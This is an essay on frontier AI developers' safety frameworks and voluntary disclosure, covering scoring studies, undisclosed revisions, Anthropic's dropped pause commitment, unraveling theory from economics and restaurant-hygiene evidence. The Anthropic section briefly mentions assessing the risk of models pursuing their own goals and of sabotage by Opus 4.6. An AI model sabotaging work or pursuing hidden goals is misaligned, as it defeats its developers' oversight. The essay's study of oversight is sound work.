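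Loose wording was already common. Stelling and colleagues, at the research organization SaferAI, scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and marked frameworks down for phrases like "may consider." Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. xAI's framework stated that the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable," which lets xAI decide both whether the risks meet that standard and whether to act if they do.

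Some of this vagueness may be unavoidable, since nobody yet knows how to measure many of these risks. The study helps identify where it could be avoided. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54% overall. On governance, such as board committees and auditors, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Banks and nuclear plants have had such arrangements for decades, so a developer that leaves them vague has chosen to. On risk analysis, the best provisions together would score only 39%, so an overseer should be more cautious about drawing conclusions from a gap there.

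The scores measure wording, which is a poor guide to conduct. A company with strong practices scores badly if its document is short. A company can also fail to do what it wrote. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model report, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to do what they wrote, which would make ambitious promises easier to make. The scorers also weren't entirely independent. Several had helped write the proposal that the criteria came from, and SaferAI had contributed to the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

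One case in the study closely matches the temptation in Myerson's dilemma. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI may have had other reasons to drop them, but an overseer who compared only companies' final documents would have missed the episode.

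### Changes that developers don't announce

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), at the University of Oxford, examined how much of this rewriting developers disclose. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and everything the companies had published to explain their revisions, then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions one commitment at a time, producing 710 entries. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what triggered a commitment, how binding it was or who had to carry it out. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

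Companies had published such an account for eight of the twelve pairs. By a strict standard, readers could not have identified 252 of the 392 material changes in those pairs (64%) from the accounts. In 134 of these cases, the company named the right group of commitments but didn't explain how they had changed. If those changes are counted as identifiable, the figure falls to 30%. The other four pairs are xAI's, and both figures exclude them because xAI published no account of its revisions.

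Excluding newly added commitments, 75% of material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. In their own accounts of the changes, the companies failed to identify 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For instance, Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling over the 2020–2024 rate from its threshold for AI that speeds up research, while its announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened." Carelessness alone should have led companies to miss both kinds of change about equally often. However, Zhu doesn't infer bad intent, because the people who write changelogs may be most eager to describe what they added.

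These figures call for caution. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, did the first round of coding and the reliability checks. The only human coder was Zhu, who had also written the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty entries, they mostly agreed with Zhu about whether a commitment had become weaker, but agreed much less about whether the company had announced a change fully or only in part. The 64% figure and the gap between 70% and 52% both depend on that distinction, and the gap is also based on only 54 strengthened commitments. The 30% figure and the finding that most changes weakened commitments are more reliable.

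Even 30% is a lot if people rely on these documents as they would on a contract. A customer who read a framework in January and only the changelog in June could easily believe that a promise still held when it didn't. Current rules don't prevent this. As Zhu describes them, SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a materially changed framework with a justification, and the European Union's code of practice asks for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A general explanation satisfies both. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. A redline, which is a marked-up copy of the old text, comes close to such a list, but readers still have to work out which edits matter.

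### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The best-known revision was Anthropic's, which the company announced and defended at length. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first framework of this kind. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

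Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so crossing a threshold was unlikely to prompt governments to act. Third, some of the safeguards that the policy would require for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

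Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

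The old promise was weaker than many people had thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund note that an escape clause in a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. They add that many readers still took the commitment as binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says that many outsiders concluded the company had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything.

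The rewrite is weak evidence about how careful Anthropic is. A pause puts any developer at a greater disadvantage when its rivals keep going, so careful and careless companies alike would have wanted to drop the promise and could have given the same reasons. The timing is more awkward for Anthropic. On February 10, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic (2026) announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Version 3.0 replaced it with a higher threshold, which a model crosses if it can compress two years of AI progress into one.

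A developer close to a limit has a motive to move it, whether the limit is badly drawn or just inconvenient. In Anthropic's favor, it told the public how close it was, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 before its policy required one. Its account of the new version of the policy was less complete. Anthropic explained the loss of the pause commitment, but Zhu counted 86 material changes in the revision. Readers could not have identified 58 of them on the strict reading, or 27 on the lenient one. Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its revisions but did not publish one for this revision, its largest.

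Version 3.0 kept the safeguards already in place. It also says Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in two situations: if the company had a clear lead and could not yet make a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or if all its serious competitors had strong safeguards and its own were weaker. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation has arisen. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, as any other developer can.

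Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with goals that it does not treat as binding and a Risk Report, published every three to six months, that assesses the overall danger from its models. This change may make its statements about risk more believable. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or pause, which gave it a reason not to admit it. The company can now describe a risk as unacceptably high and continue its work, so it has less reason to avoid saying so.

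The drawback is that the admission may achieve less. Williams and Freund observe that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and that a worrying report followed by a release won't provoke the same reaction. They were critical at first but came to prefer an honest statement of constraints to a promise that the company would not have kept. They remain concerned that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. Version 3.0 required outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances. In April, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers.

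## Predicting what a developer would reveal if nothing were required

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports because it has committed to doing so. According to a well-known argument in economics, even if no law, policy or promise required a developer to publish its test results, it would reveal nearly all of them, because silence would make it look worse than the truth would. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

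### How silence unravels

Suppose the developer has verifiable proof of the safety score, which is again between 0 and 1. The overseer still sets leniency equal to the score it expects.

If every developer keeps quiet, the overseer expects a score of 0.5 and grants each of them 0.5. Any developer that scores above 0.5 would do better by showing its proof. Once they all do, the remaining silent developers score between 0 and 0.5 and average 0.25. Any developer between 0.25 and 0.5 then does better by disclosing, which lowers the average of the silent ones to 0.125. After ten rounds, the overseer treats silence as a score below 0.0005. Economists call this *unraveling*. It needn't take any time, because both sides can work out the end result and act on it from the start.

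A single equation gives the end point. Suppose developers above some cutoff $c$ disclose and the rest don't. The silent ones average $c/2$, and a developer exactly at the cutoff must be equally happy either way:

$$c=\frac{c}{2}\quad\text{so}\quad c=0.$$

Only a developer with the worst possible model has nothing to gain by disclosing, so overseers can infer from its silence that its model is the worst. This result holds however the scores are spread, because in any group of silent developers whose scores differ, at least one scores above the group's average and would gain by disclosing.

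Average leniency is still 0.5 at the end, but the average squared mismatch between leniency and score has fallen from 0.083 to zero. Developers as a group have gained nothing, and those scoring below 0.5 have lost. A developer with a score of 0.4 would prefer that everyone stayed silent, but it discloses because the overseer would treat its score as zero if it didn't.

Safe developers in a trusted industry preferred a vague framework because testing was expensive. If proof is free, a safe developer does better by disclosing, even if the public already trusts 99% of the industry.

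### What the argument assumes

For silence to suggest bad results, the overseer has to know that the developer has the evidence. A restaurant can't pretend it wasn't just inspected, but AI developers choose which tests to run, and outsiders never hear about many of them. Silence is less damning when the developer may not have run the test.

Disclosure must also have no downside, but a detailed account of a biology test might help an attacker, and a list of training data might help a rival or a plaintiff. The evidence must be impossible to fake as well, and most figures in a model report can be faked.

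For silence to hurt a developer, its audience has to be skeptical enough to notice that something is missing and assume the worst. The audience must also know whether a high or low score is better. A high score for finding software flaws impresses a customer and worries a regulator, so neither can be sure what a developer's silence about it means. Finally, the audience's opinion has to matter to the developer, and a regulator's won't if it has no power to attach conditions to a release.

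### The case for leaving disclosure to developers

If these assumptions nearly held, governments could punish false statements, make sure trustworthy testing was cheap, and leave the rest to competition. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, point out that the unraveling argument has inspired truth-in-advertising laws, certification agencies and standardized labels. They add that industry groups often oppose mandatory disclosure, and that it is hard to implement and enforce.

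Another reason, specific to AI, is that tests go out of date. If a 2023 law had required quick tests of biological knowledge, such as Anthropic's, the results would have been of little use by 2026. Under voluntary disclosure, a developer with a safe model has a reason to find a better test when the old one no longer distinguishes it from other developers.

Even a developer that cares only about money will disclose a score of 0.6 if its customers would otherwise assume 0.3. Frontier developers also sell to banks and government agencies, which ought to be skeptical because they buy repeatedly and can afford experts.

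There is also some experimental support. Jin and colleagues recount that Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey reported in 1989 that laboratory sellers who could stay silent about an item's quality ended up revealing it to competing bidders, who took silence as a bad sign. The auction may have helped bidders draw that inference, though, because bidders can influence one another's prices. An overseer deciding alone about one developer has to draw it without that help.

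### A laboratory test of skepticism

Jin and colleagues designed a simpler experiment to test whether people do draw that inference. In the 2018 revision of their paper, they describe sessions with 324 people at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired the participants at random and showed one of each pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number or skip, but couldn't lie. The other participant, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for guesses closer to the truth, and senders earned more for higher guesses.

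Senders and receivers both knew these rules, so the assumptions of the unraveling argument held almost exactly. Every sender with a 2 or above should have reported it, and every receiver who saw no report should have guessed 1.

Senders with a 4 or 5 reported it about 95% of the time, and those with a 3 more than 80% of the time. But those with a 2 reported it only 44.5% of the time, and those with a 1 only 11%. Senders with a 2 usually did better by not reporting it, because receivers who got no feedback after each round guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average when they saw no report.

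The receivers understood that senders almost never admitted to a 1, but they underestimated how often senders with a 2 or 3 reported it. As a result, they guessed too high when a sender stayed silent. Many of them had played both roles and had shrewdly withheld low numbers as senders. Raising the stakes tenfold didn't improve receivers' guesses.

But a guess of 1 would have been too low. The senders' reporting rates imply that roughly half of those who stayed silent had a 1 and a third had a 2, so the average hidden number was around 1.75. An overseer facing senders like these should treat silence as a bad sign without assuming the worst.

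A guess of 2.25 on the range from 1 to 5 corresponds to a safety score of 0.31. If overseers always treated silent developers as scoring 0.31, every developer below 0.31 would stay silent, and their average score would be about 0.16. The average squared mismatch would be 0.01, which is better than the 0.023 that an inspector achieved by sorting models at 0.6. By that measure, even a somewhat gullible audience gets most of the benefit of full disclosure. But all of the remaining error is excess leniency toward the most dangerous models, and the measure gives it the same weight as an equally large error about a safe model.

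Repeated feedback cured the gullibility. After every round, Jin and colleagues told one group of 90 participants what the secret number had been. Their guesses after silence fell to 1.9 on average over the whole session, and by the last 15 rounds they had almost stopped guessing too high. Late in the session, some participants also received a table showing how often senders had reported and withheld each number, but it didn't improve their guesses.

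In the published version (2021), Jin and colleagues likewise conclude that many receivers are too trusting without repeated feedback. In the working paper, they suggest that voluntary disclosure should work for a cereal's crunchiness, which buyers discover when they eat it, but work badly for the cleanliness of a restaurant's kitchen. Dangerous capabilities in AI models are much more like the kitchen's cleanliness, because if a developer says nothing about whether its model can help build a weapon, an overseer may not find out for years, if ever.

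Most of the participants were undergraduates, who earned $26.60 on average. A professional regulator may well be more suspicious than they were. But they played 45 rounds of a game with five known outcomes, and no regulator gets that much practice with frontier models.

### Restaurant hygiene

Field studies show what businesses disclose voluntarily when they have something to lose. The best-known one looks at restaurants in Los Angeles County. In December 1997, after a television report showed filthy kitchens, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades. From January 1998, inspectors gave every restaurant a card with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. Cities within the county could decide whether and when to adopt the rule. Until a city did, its restaurants received the same cards but did not have to display them.

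Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used this variation to compare compulsory with voluntary display. They followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 and adjusted for changes in the scoring rules. Inspection scores rose by 4.40 points where display was compulsory and by 3.25 where it was voluntary. Customers also responded to the cards. A restaurant's revenue hadn't varied with its hygiene score before, but under compulsory display it rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and fell by 1% at C restaurants. Under voluntary display, revenue rose by 3.3% at A restaurants, and the study could not reliably distinguish the effects at B and C restaurants from that figure.

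Jin and Leslie caution against treating the similar rise in scores as strong evidence for or against voluntary disclosure. Restaurants in the voluntary cities could see that compulsory display was probably coming and may have cleaned up in advance. Customers may also have been confused, because news coverage emphasized the compulsory rule without explaining that it didn't yet apply in many cities. In addition, the main results concern scores and revenue, whereas the unraveling argument is about which restaurants would put up their cards.

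It is also unclear whether the kitchens got cleaner, because inspectors might have become more generous once a bad grade could ruin a business. Jin and Leslie cited a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness as evidence of cleaner kitchens. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that this result did not hold up with better data and methods. The effect on revenue doesn't depend on the hospital data, so customers do seem to have used the grades. But higher scores may partly reflect easier grading, and the same could happen to any safety score that developers compete on.

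Maricopa County in Arizona provides a more direct test. Since October 2011, inspectors there have arrived unannounced and asked the manager, before starting, whether the county may post the resulting grade online. A restaurant that refuses is listed as "not participating." *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) examined about 65,000 such inspections and found that managers agreed in only 58% of them. As expected, restaurants with an A agreed more often than those with a B, which agreed more often than those with a C or D. Yet 49% of those that refused would have received an A. Among restaurants with an A, the very best were less likely to agree than those that only just earned the grade, perhaps because looking unconcerned does little harm to a restaurant with an excellent reputation.

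Two features of the Arizona system made it easier for restaurants not to disclose their grades. The county published the detailed violations anyway, along with the chart for converting them into grades, so a refusal hid little from a determined customer. Managers also had to decide before they knew the result, as a developer does if it agrees in advance to let an outside evaluator publish its findings. Still, managers declined over 40% of the time, even though disclosure cost almost nothing and nobody could fake it. A customer who assumed the worst about every restaurant that didn't disclose would have been badly wrong about half of them.

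### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest measure of voluntary disclosure by AI companies is an index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators for their flagship models, with one point for each indicator. The indicators include the computing power used in training, whether the company evaluated risks before release and published the results at the time, and how it reports security incidents. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

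The fall in the average score exaggerates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rewrote the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. It also scored four companies for the first time, and these averaged about 22. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

Some of the decline came from developers disclosing less, not from changes in the indicators. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for Llama 4. AI21 Labs, among the top three scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

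As of early December 2026 there was no newer edition, but a smaller study avoids the problem of changing criteria. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the 2025 indicators, all about the first and largest stage of training, to 41 releases of models that anyone can download. In 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family, disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Three of DeepSeek's releases scored 6 out of 24, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. An AI model did the first round of scoring. One researcher checked every score, and the second then reviewed all of the first's work instead of scoring independently. The study excludes closed models such as Claude and GPT and does not cover safety testing.

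The companies' response to the index is a small test of unraveling. The researchers offered each company a standard format, an expert reader and publicity for good results. In 2024, 74% of the companies they approached agreed to submit a report. In 2025, seven of 23 did (30%), and the researchers compiled the information themselves for six of the companies they scored, including Anthropic. If customers and regulators had treated a refusal as an admission of poor results, more companies would presumably have agreed to report.

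Some companies seem to face such an audience. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which can ask questions before they sign a contract. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), occupy the exact middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. This conflicts with unraveling, in which the company with the best evidence in any silent group should want to disclose it.

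Stanford HAI concludes from the wide spread that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, not on industry-wide incentives. That conclusion may be premature, because companies with different customers face different incentives, and the lead of the business-oriented companies suggests that these differences affect transparency. But with only 13 companies, it is hard to separate the effect of a company's customers from that of its culture.

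The index is a poor guide to how dangerous a secretive company's models are. Only ten of its 100 indicators fall under risks and the safeguards built into the model, though a few others, such as incident reporting, also concern safety. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects on society. A company facing copyright lawsuits has good reason to say little about its training data even if its model is safe. Most companies did publish some evaluations of risk, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them, and a published evaluation can leave out the worst results.

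A missing document is easier to notice when the public expects it. Google published its model report for Gemini 2.5 late, and British lawmakers took up the matter because the company had publicly committed to releasing such reports. Without that commitment, they might not have known the report was missing.

The low scores are good evidence that an overseer can't count on frontier developers to disclose everything voluntarily. They don't refute Grossman and Milgrom, whose conclusion holds only under assumptions that the AI industry doesn't meet. They also don't show whether the companies that stay silent about safety have worse results than those that publish. Bederson and colleagues could answer that question about restaurants because the county had inspected all of them and published the details. The equivalent for AI would be one laboratory running the same safety tests on every frontier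 model and comparing the results with what each developer chose to publish.

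## Finding out why a developer is silent

Until someone runs that comparison, an overseer who finds a result missing from a model report has to work out why, because the right response depends on the reason. For example, protecting a developer from lawsuits won't help if the developer is silent because its customers never ask.

### When the developer may not have tested

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) dropped the assumption that the audience knows the evidence exists, and *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) developed the idea. A company with no information can't prove that it has none, so a company with bad news can pretend to have none too.

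Suppose a share $u$ of developers never ran the safety test. They have nothing to publish, and their models score 0.5 on average. The rest know their scores and publish any above a cutoff $c$. The silent group then contains the untested developers and a share $(1-u)c$ that tested and hid a score averaging $c/2$. A developer exactly at the cutoff must do equally well by publishing its score or by getting the average of the silent group:

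$$c=\frac{u\times\frac12+(1-u)c\times\frac{c}{2}}{u+(1-u)c}\quad\text{so}\quad c=\frac{\sqrt u}{1+\sqrt u}.$$

In *Module 4* of a set of Duke University lecture slides, Jiang (2025) derives the general equation, which doesn't require scores to be evenly spread.

If half of developers test, the cutoff is about 0.41. Around 71% of developers are silent, but only 29% of those are hiding a result. If 90% test, the cutoff falls to 0.24, and 68% of silent developers are hiding a result. Even if 99% test, the bottom 9% of scores stay hidden. The overseer should therefore become more suspicious of silence as testing becomes routine, but the worst models always get more leniency than they would if their scores were known. With half of developers testing, a developer that knows its model scored 0.05 receives leniency of 0.41 by staying silent.

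The formula may be too lenient toward silent developers that haven't tested their models. A company might skip a test because it expects its model to fail, in which case untested models are worse than average.

Jung and Kwon identified a sign that a company was withholding information. If outsiders learn bad news on their own and the company then publishes information showing that things are not as bad as feared, it probably had that information already. Suppose a developer is hiding a score of 0.3 while the overseer's leniency for silence is 0.41. A researcher then finds a flaw in the model, and the overseer lowers that leniency to 0.2. The developer now does better by publishing its score. The date of the test matters because a developer that ran it only after the researcher's discovery wasn't hiding the score before. Jiang adds that bad news about other companies in the industry can also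 prompt such disclosures.

The natural remedy is to require developers to disclose which tests they ran and when, but not the results. An overseer who knows that a developer has a result can treat its silence as bad news, and the unraveling argument applies again. But a developer may then prefer not to test.

### When publishing costs something

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) explains why a firm might withhold evidence even when everyone knows it exists. In the paper's model, publishing has a fixed cost. For an AI developer, this might be the staff time needed to prepare the evidence, the help that publication gives attackers or the advantage it gives rivals.

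If the cost is $k$, a developer that publishes a score of $s$ ends up with $s-k$. The silent developers average $c/2$, so the cutoff satisfies

$$c-k=\frac{c}{2}\quad\text{so}\quad c=2k.$$

Developers with scores in the bottom fifth stay silent when disclosure has a cost of 0.1, and all developers stay silent when the cost is 0.5. The cutoff score for disclosing is twice the cost because a developer compares its score with the average of the silent group, which rises as better developers join it.

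The share of hidden scores falls in proportion to the cost, so halving the cost from 0.1 to 0.05 halves the share from a fifth to a tenth. Uncertainty about testing is harder to reduce. Halving the hidden range, from the bottom 24% of scores to the bottom 12%, would require the share of developers that test to rise from 90% to about 98%.

A cost doesn't always prevent full disclosure, though. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, call the idea that it does common but incorrect. Suppose that publishing costs 30% of the score, perhaps because safer models have more safeguards that competitors could copy. A developer at the cutoff would keep $0.7c$ by publishing and get $0.5c$ by staying silent, so every developer publishes. Costs cause silence when they are large relative to what the evidence is worth to the developer. If a developer says that a bad result is too costly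 to publish, the overseer should ask why that particular result is. There may be a good reason, since the most alarming result of a biology test may also be the one that would help an attacker most.

A developer may be silent to keep a result from attackers or rivals. An overseer can test this by offering to look at the result in confidence or with the dangerous details removed. If that is the reason, the offer should make the developer much more willing to share. A refusal suggests another reason, such as fear of legal action.

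### When written findings become evidence

A safety test produces emails, logs and reports, and a plaintiff can use them to show that the company knew about a flaw. IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* warns that this gives AI companies a reason not to document their tests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the same argument about safety-critical industries, where lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing. It cites the Grimshaw case over the Ford Pinto, in which the company's internal discussion of risk counted against it.

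This cost differs from Verrecchia's because the developer may incur it without publishing anything. Even a private document can end up in court, so the developer has a reason never to write the finding down.

In October 2025, for example, Judge Yvonne Williams ruled on four internal Meta documents about research on teenagers, as part of litigation over social media. According to the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" parts of their research to reduce the company's liability. Legal privilege normally keeps a lawyer's advice confidential, but Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought the advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She did not decide whether it had done so. In Bloomberg Law's *Meta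 Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, a Meta spokesperson called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions."

Federal judges have taken a different approach in related cases. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge kept lawyers' messages about a slide deck confidential but ordered Meta to hand over the original deck. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) covers an August hearing at which Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice, which privilege doesn't protect. She added that even when privilege protects an instruction to change a report, a witness may still be able to describe what the report contained before the change.

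These rulings make it harder to hide a finding once it exists, but they may also strengthen the motive for never recording one. Although none concerned AI, an AI developer's lawyers could draw the same lesson.

Lawsuits can also encourage disclosure, since a company that hid a known danger may face a larger claim later. Liu-Watts (2016), in *A Back-of-the-Envelope Structural Estimator of Disclosure Costs*, studied companies' earnings forecasts and found that the risk of litigation may help explain why some companies behave as if disclosure costs them nothing. Liability is more likely to silence a developer if the law punishes knowing about a danger more heavily than hiding it.

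Proposed remedies differ in how much protection they offer. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted protection for those who disclose a risk before a fix is ready. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, notes that in cyber insurance, companies bury investigation findings that might prove negligence. It recommends easy, anonymized incident reporting but opposes blanket immunity for companies that meet a certified standard. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that outside verification could reduce a developer's liability by letting it show that it followed good practice.

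Blanket immunity would remove developers' fear of keeping records, but also a reason to prevent accidents. A narrower rule could keep a report from counting as an admission of fault while leaving the developer liable for any harm its model causes. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* favors a duty to keep records that outsiders can scrutinize. That duty would work well with the narrower rule, because protecting reports is of little use if developers have nothing written down to report.

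### When the audience doesn't object

A developer needs none of these reasons to stay silent if its audience isn't suspicious enough of silence. In the laboratory game, receivers who got no feedback made this mistake. Jin and colleagues also asked senders what they expected receivers to guess. The senders' expectations were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld, so they seem to have been knowingly exploiting the receivers' mistake.

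An overseer can look for the same weakness in its own records. If a bank offers developers the same contract whether or not they provide a test result, it gives them no reason to provide one. A commentary on VoxEU, a site for economists, recommends that policymakers help customers "understand the sound of silence," but a general warning may not be enough. Publishing what later came to light about models whose developers had said nothing would be the equivalent of the laboratory's feedback. Until such a record exists, an overseer could mark missing results prominently and decide in advance what terms a developer gets without them.

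### When audiences want opposite results

Bond and Zeng (2022), in *Silence is safest*, show that a company may stay silent when it doesn't know whether its audience will welcome a high score or worry about it. For this to happen, the company must also dislike risk.

Suppose a model's capability $h$ lies between 0 and 1. If customers turn out to matter most, publishing is worth $h$ to the developer, and if the regulator does, it is worth $1-h$. Each is equally likely, so publishing is worth 0.5 on average whatever the result, but an extreme result is a bigger gamble. Let the developer subtract the variance, $(h-0.5)^2$, for the risk, and let publishing bring 0.04 in goodwill. It then publishes when

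$$0.5+0.04-(h-0.5)^2>0.5,$$

which means only when $h$ is between 0.3 and 0.7. The silent developers have very capable or very weak models, and these average 0.5, so silence is worth 0.5 to either audience. A regulator who assumed that every silent developer had a very capable model would be wrong about half of them.

In *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Bond and Zeng cite two studies in support of their argument. One found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. The other, the Arizona restaurant study, found a similar reluctance among the very best restaurants. Neither study closely matches the argument, since few people want a dirty kitchen or a badly ranked school. The best restaurants and schools may simply have felt no need to advertise.

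The pattern can also reverse. Morgan and Stocken (2018) find that moderate results stay hidden when a manager's preferences respond to a company's condition about as strongly as investors' do, and they consider this version more consistent with the existing evidence. An overseer should therefore be careful about using the pattern of missing results to infer a developer's motive.

A frontier developer's published report usually reaches customers and the regulator at the same time, which makes the gamble smaller than in the example. The developer is still uncertain how the regulator will react. The regulator can reduce that uncertainty by announcing beforehand what a high score would trigger, such as a particular safeguard instead of a ban.

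### When the overseer can use the evidence to set terms

In the cases discussed so far, a developer with a good result could always gain by proving it. It may not gain if the other side can use the proof to negotiate better terms for itself. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies situations in which one party discloses evidence and the other then makes an offer, such as a price or an insurance contract.

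Suppose only one insurer will cover a developer's accidents. Let $v$ be the cover's value to the developer minus the insurer's cost of providing it, and suppose $v$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across developers. The insurer could work out $v$ from the developer's private records. If a developer with a $v$ of 0.8 discloses its records, the insurer charges a markup of 0.8 and the developer gains nothing from the deal. If no developer discloses, the insurer's best markup is 0.5. Developers with $v$ above 0.5 then buy the cover and keep the difference between $v$ and the markup, while those below 0.5 go without.

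Developers can do better by proving only that their value lies within a range. Suppose each shows that its value is between 0.5 and 1, or between 0.25 and 0.5, and so on, halving each time. The insurer then does best by setting its markup at the bottom of each developer's range, so every developer gets cover.

| What developers disclose | Developers' average gain | Insurer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
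| Everything | 0 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| The range | 0.167 | 0.333 |

All three can be equilibria. If a developer departs from the expected disclosure, the insurer assumes the highest value consistent with the evidence the developer showed, so the developer gains nothing by departing.

Ali and colleagues prove a much more general result. They compare the disclosure game with *information design*, in which the informed party commits in advance to a rule for what the other side will see. Any pair of average payoffs that such a rule can produce can also arise, at least approximately, in some equilibrium where the informed party chooses what to disclose without committing in advance. The possible outcomes therefore range from full disclosure to complete silence, with many kinds of partial disclosure in between.

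Their result needs three assumptions. First, the informed party never does strictly better by revealing everything than by leaving the other side uncertain. Second, every possible message has a worst-case type that nobody who could send it wants to be taken for. Third, the range of types and the other side's responses are smooth enough that small changes in belief don't cause unavoidable jumps. With only two types, some of the outcomes can disappear.

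The first assumption fails in the simple safety game, where a developer with a score of 0.9 benefits from proving it. The result therefore limits where an overseer can apply Grossman and Milgrom's argument, but doesn't overturn it. A regulator that only decides how lenient to be can treat silence as bad news, but an insurer or customer that negotiates a price can do so only if it knows which of the possible equilibria it is in.

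A promise about how the evidence will be used could make developers more willing to disclose it. If a law capped the insurer's markup at 0.5, developers above that level would lose nothing by opening their records. Ali and colleagues discuss a similar question about genetic tests, which US law bars health insurers from using to set their terms. They conclude that people seeking insurance may gain or lose from being able to disclose their results, depending on the equilibrium.

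### Telling the causes apart

If the lowest published score is 0.24, two explanations fit it equally well. Either a tenth of developers didn't test and publishing is free, or all of them tested and publishing costs 0.12. The published scores average 0.62 in both cases, but 68% of developers publish in the first case and 76% in the second.

Liu-Watts uses such differences to estimate the cost from the lowest disclosure, the average disclosure and how often companies disclose. In this example, all scores average 0.5, so the hidden or unknown scores must average 0.24 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. Subtracting that average from the lowest published score gives a cost of zero in the first case and 0.12 in the second. Liu-Watts applied the estimator to earnings forecasts and found a positive cost for about two in ten of the companies that made them.

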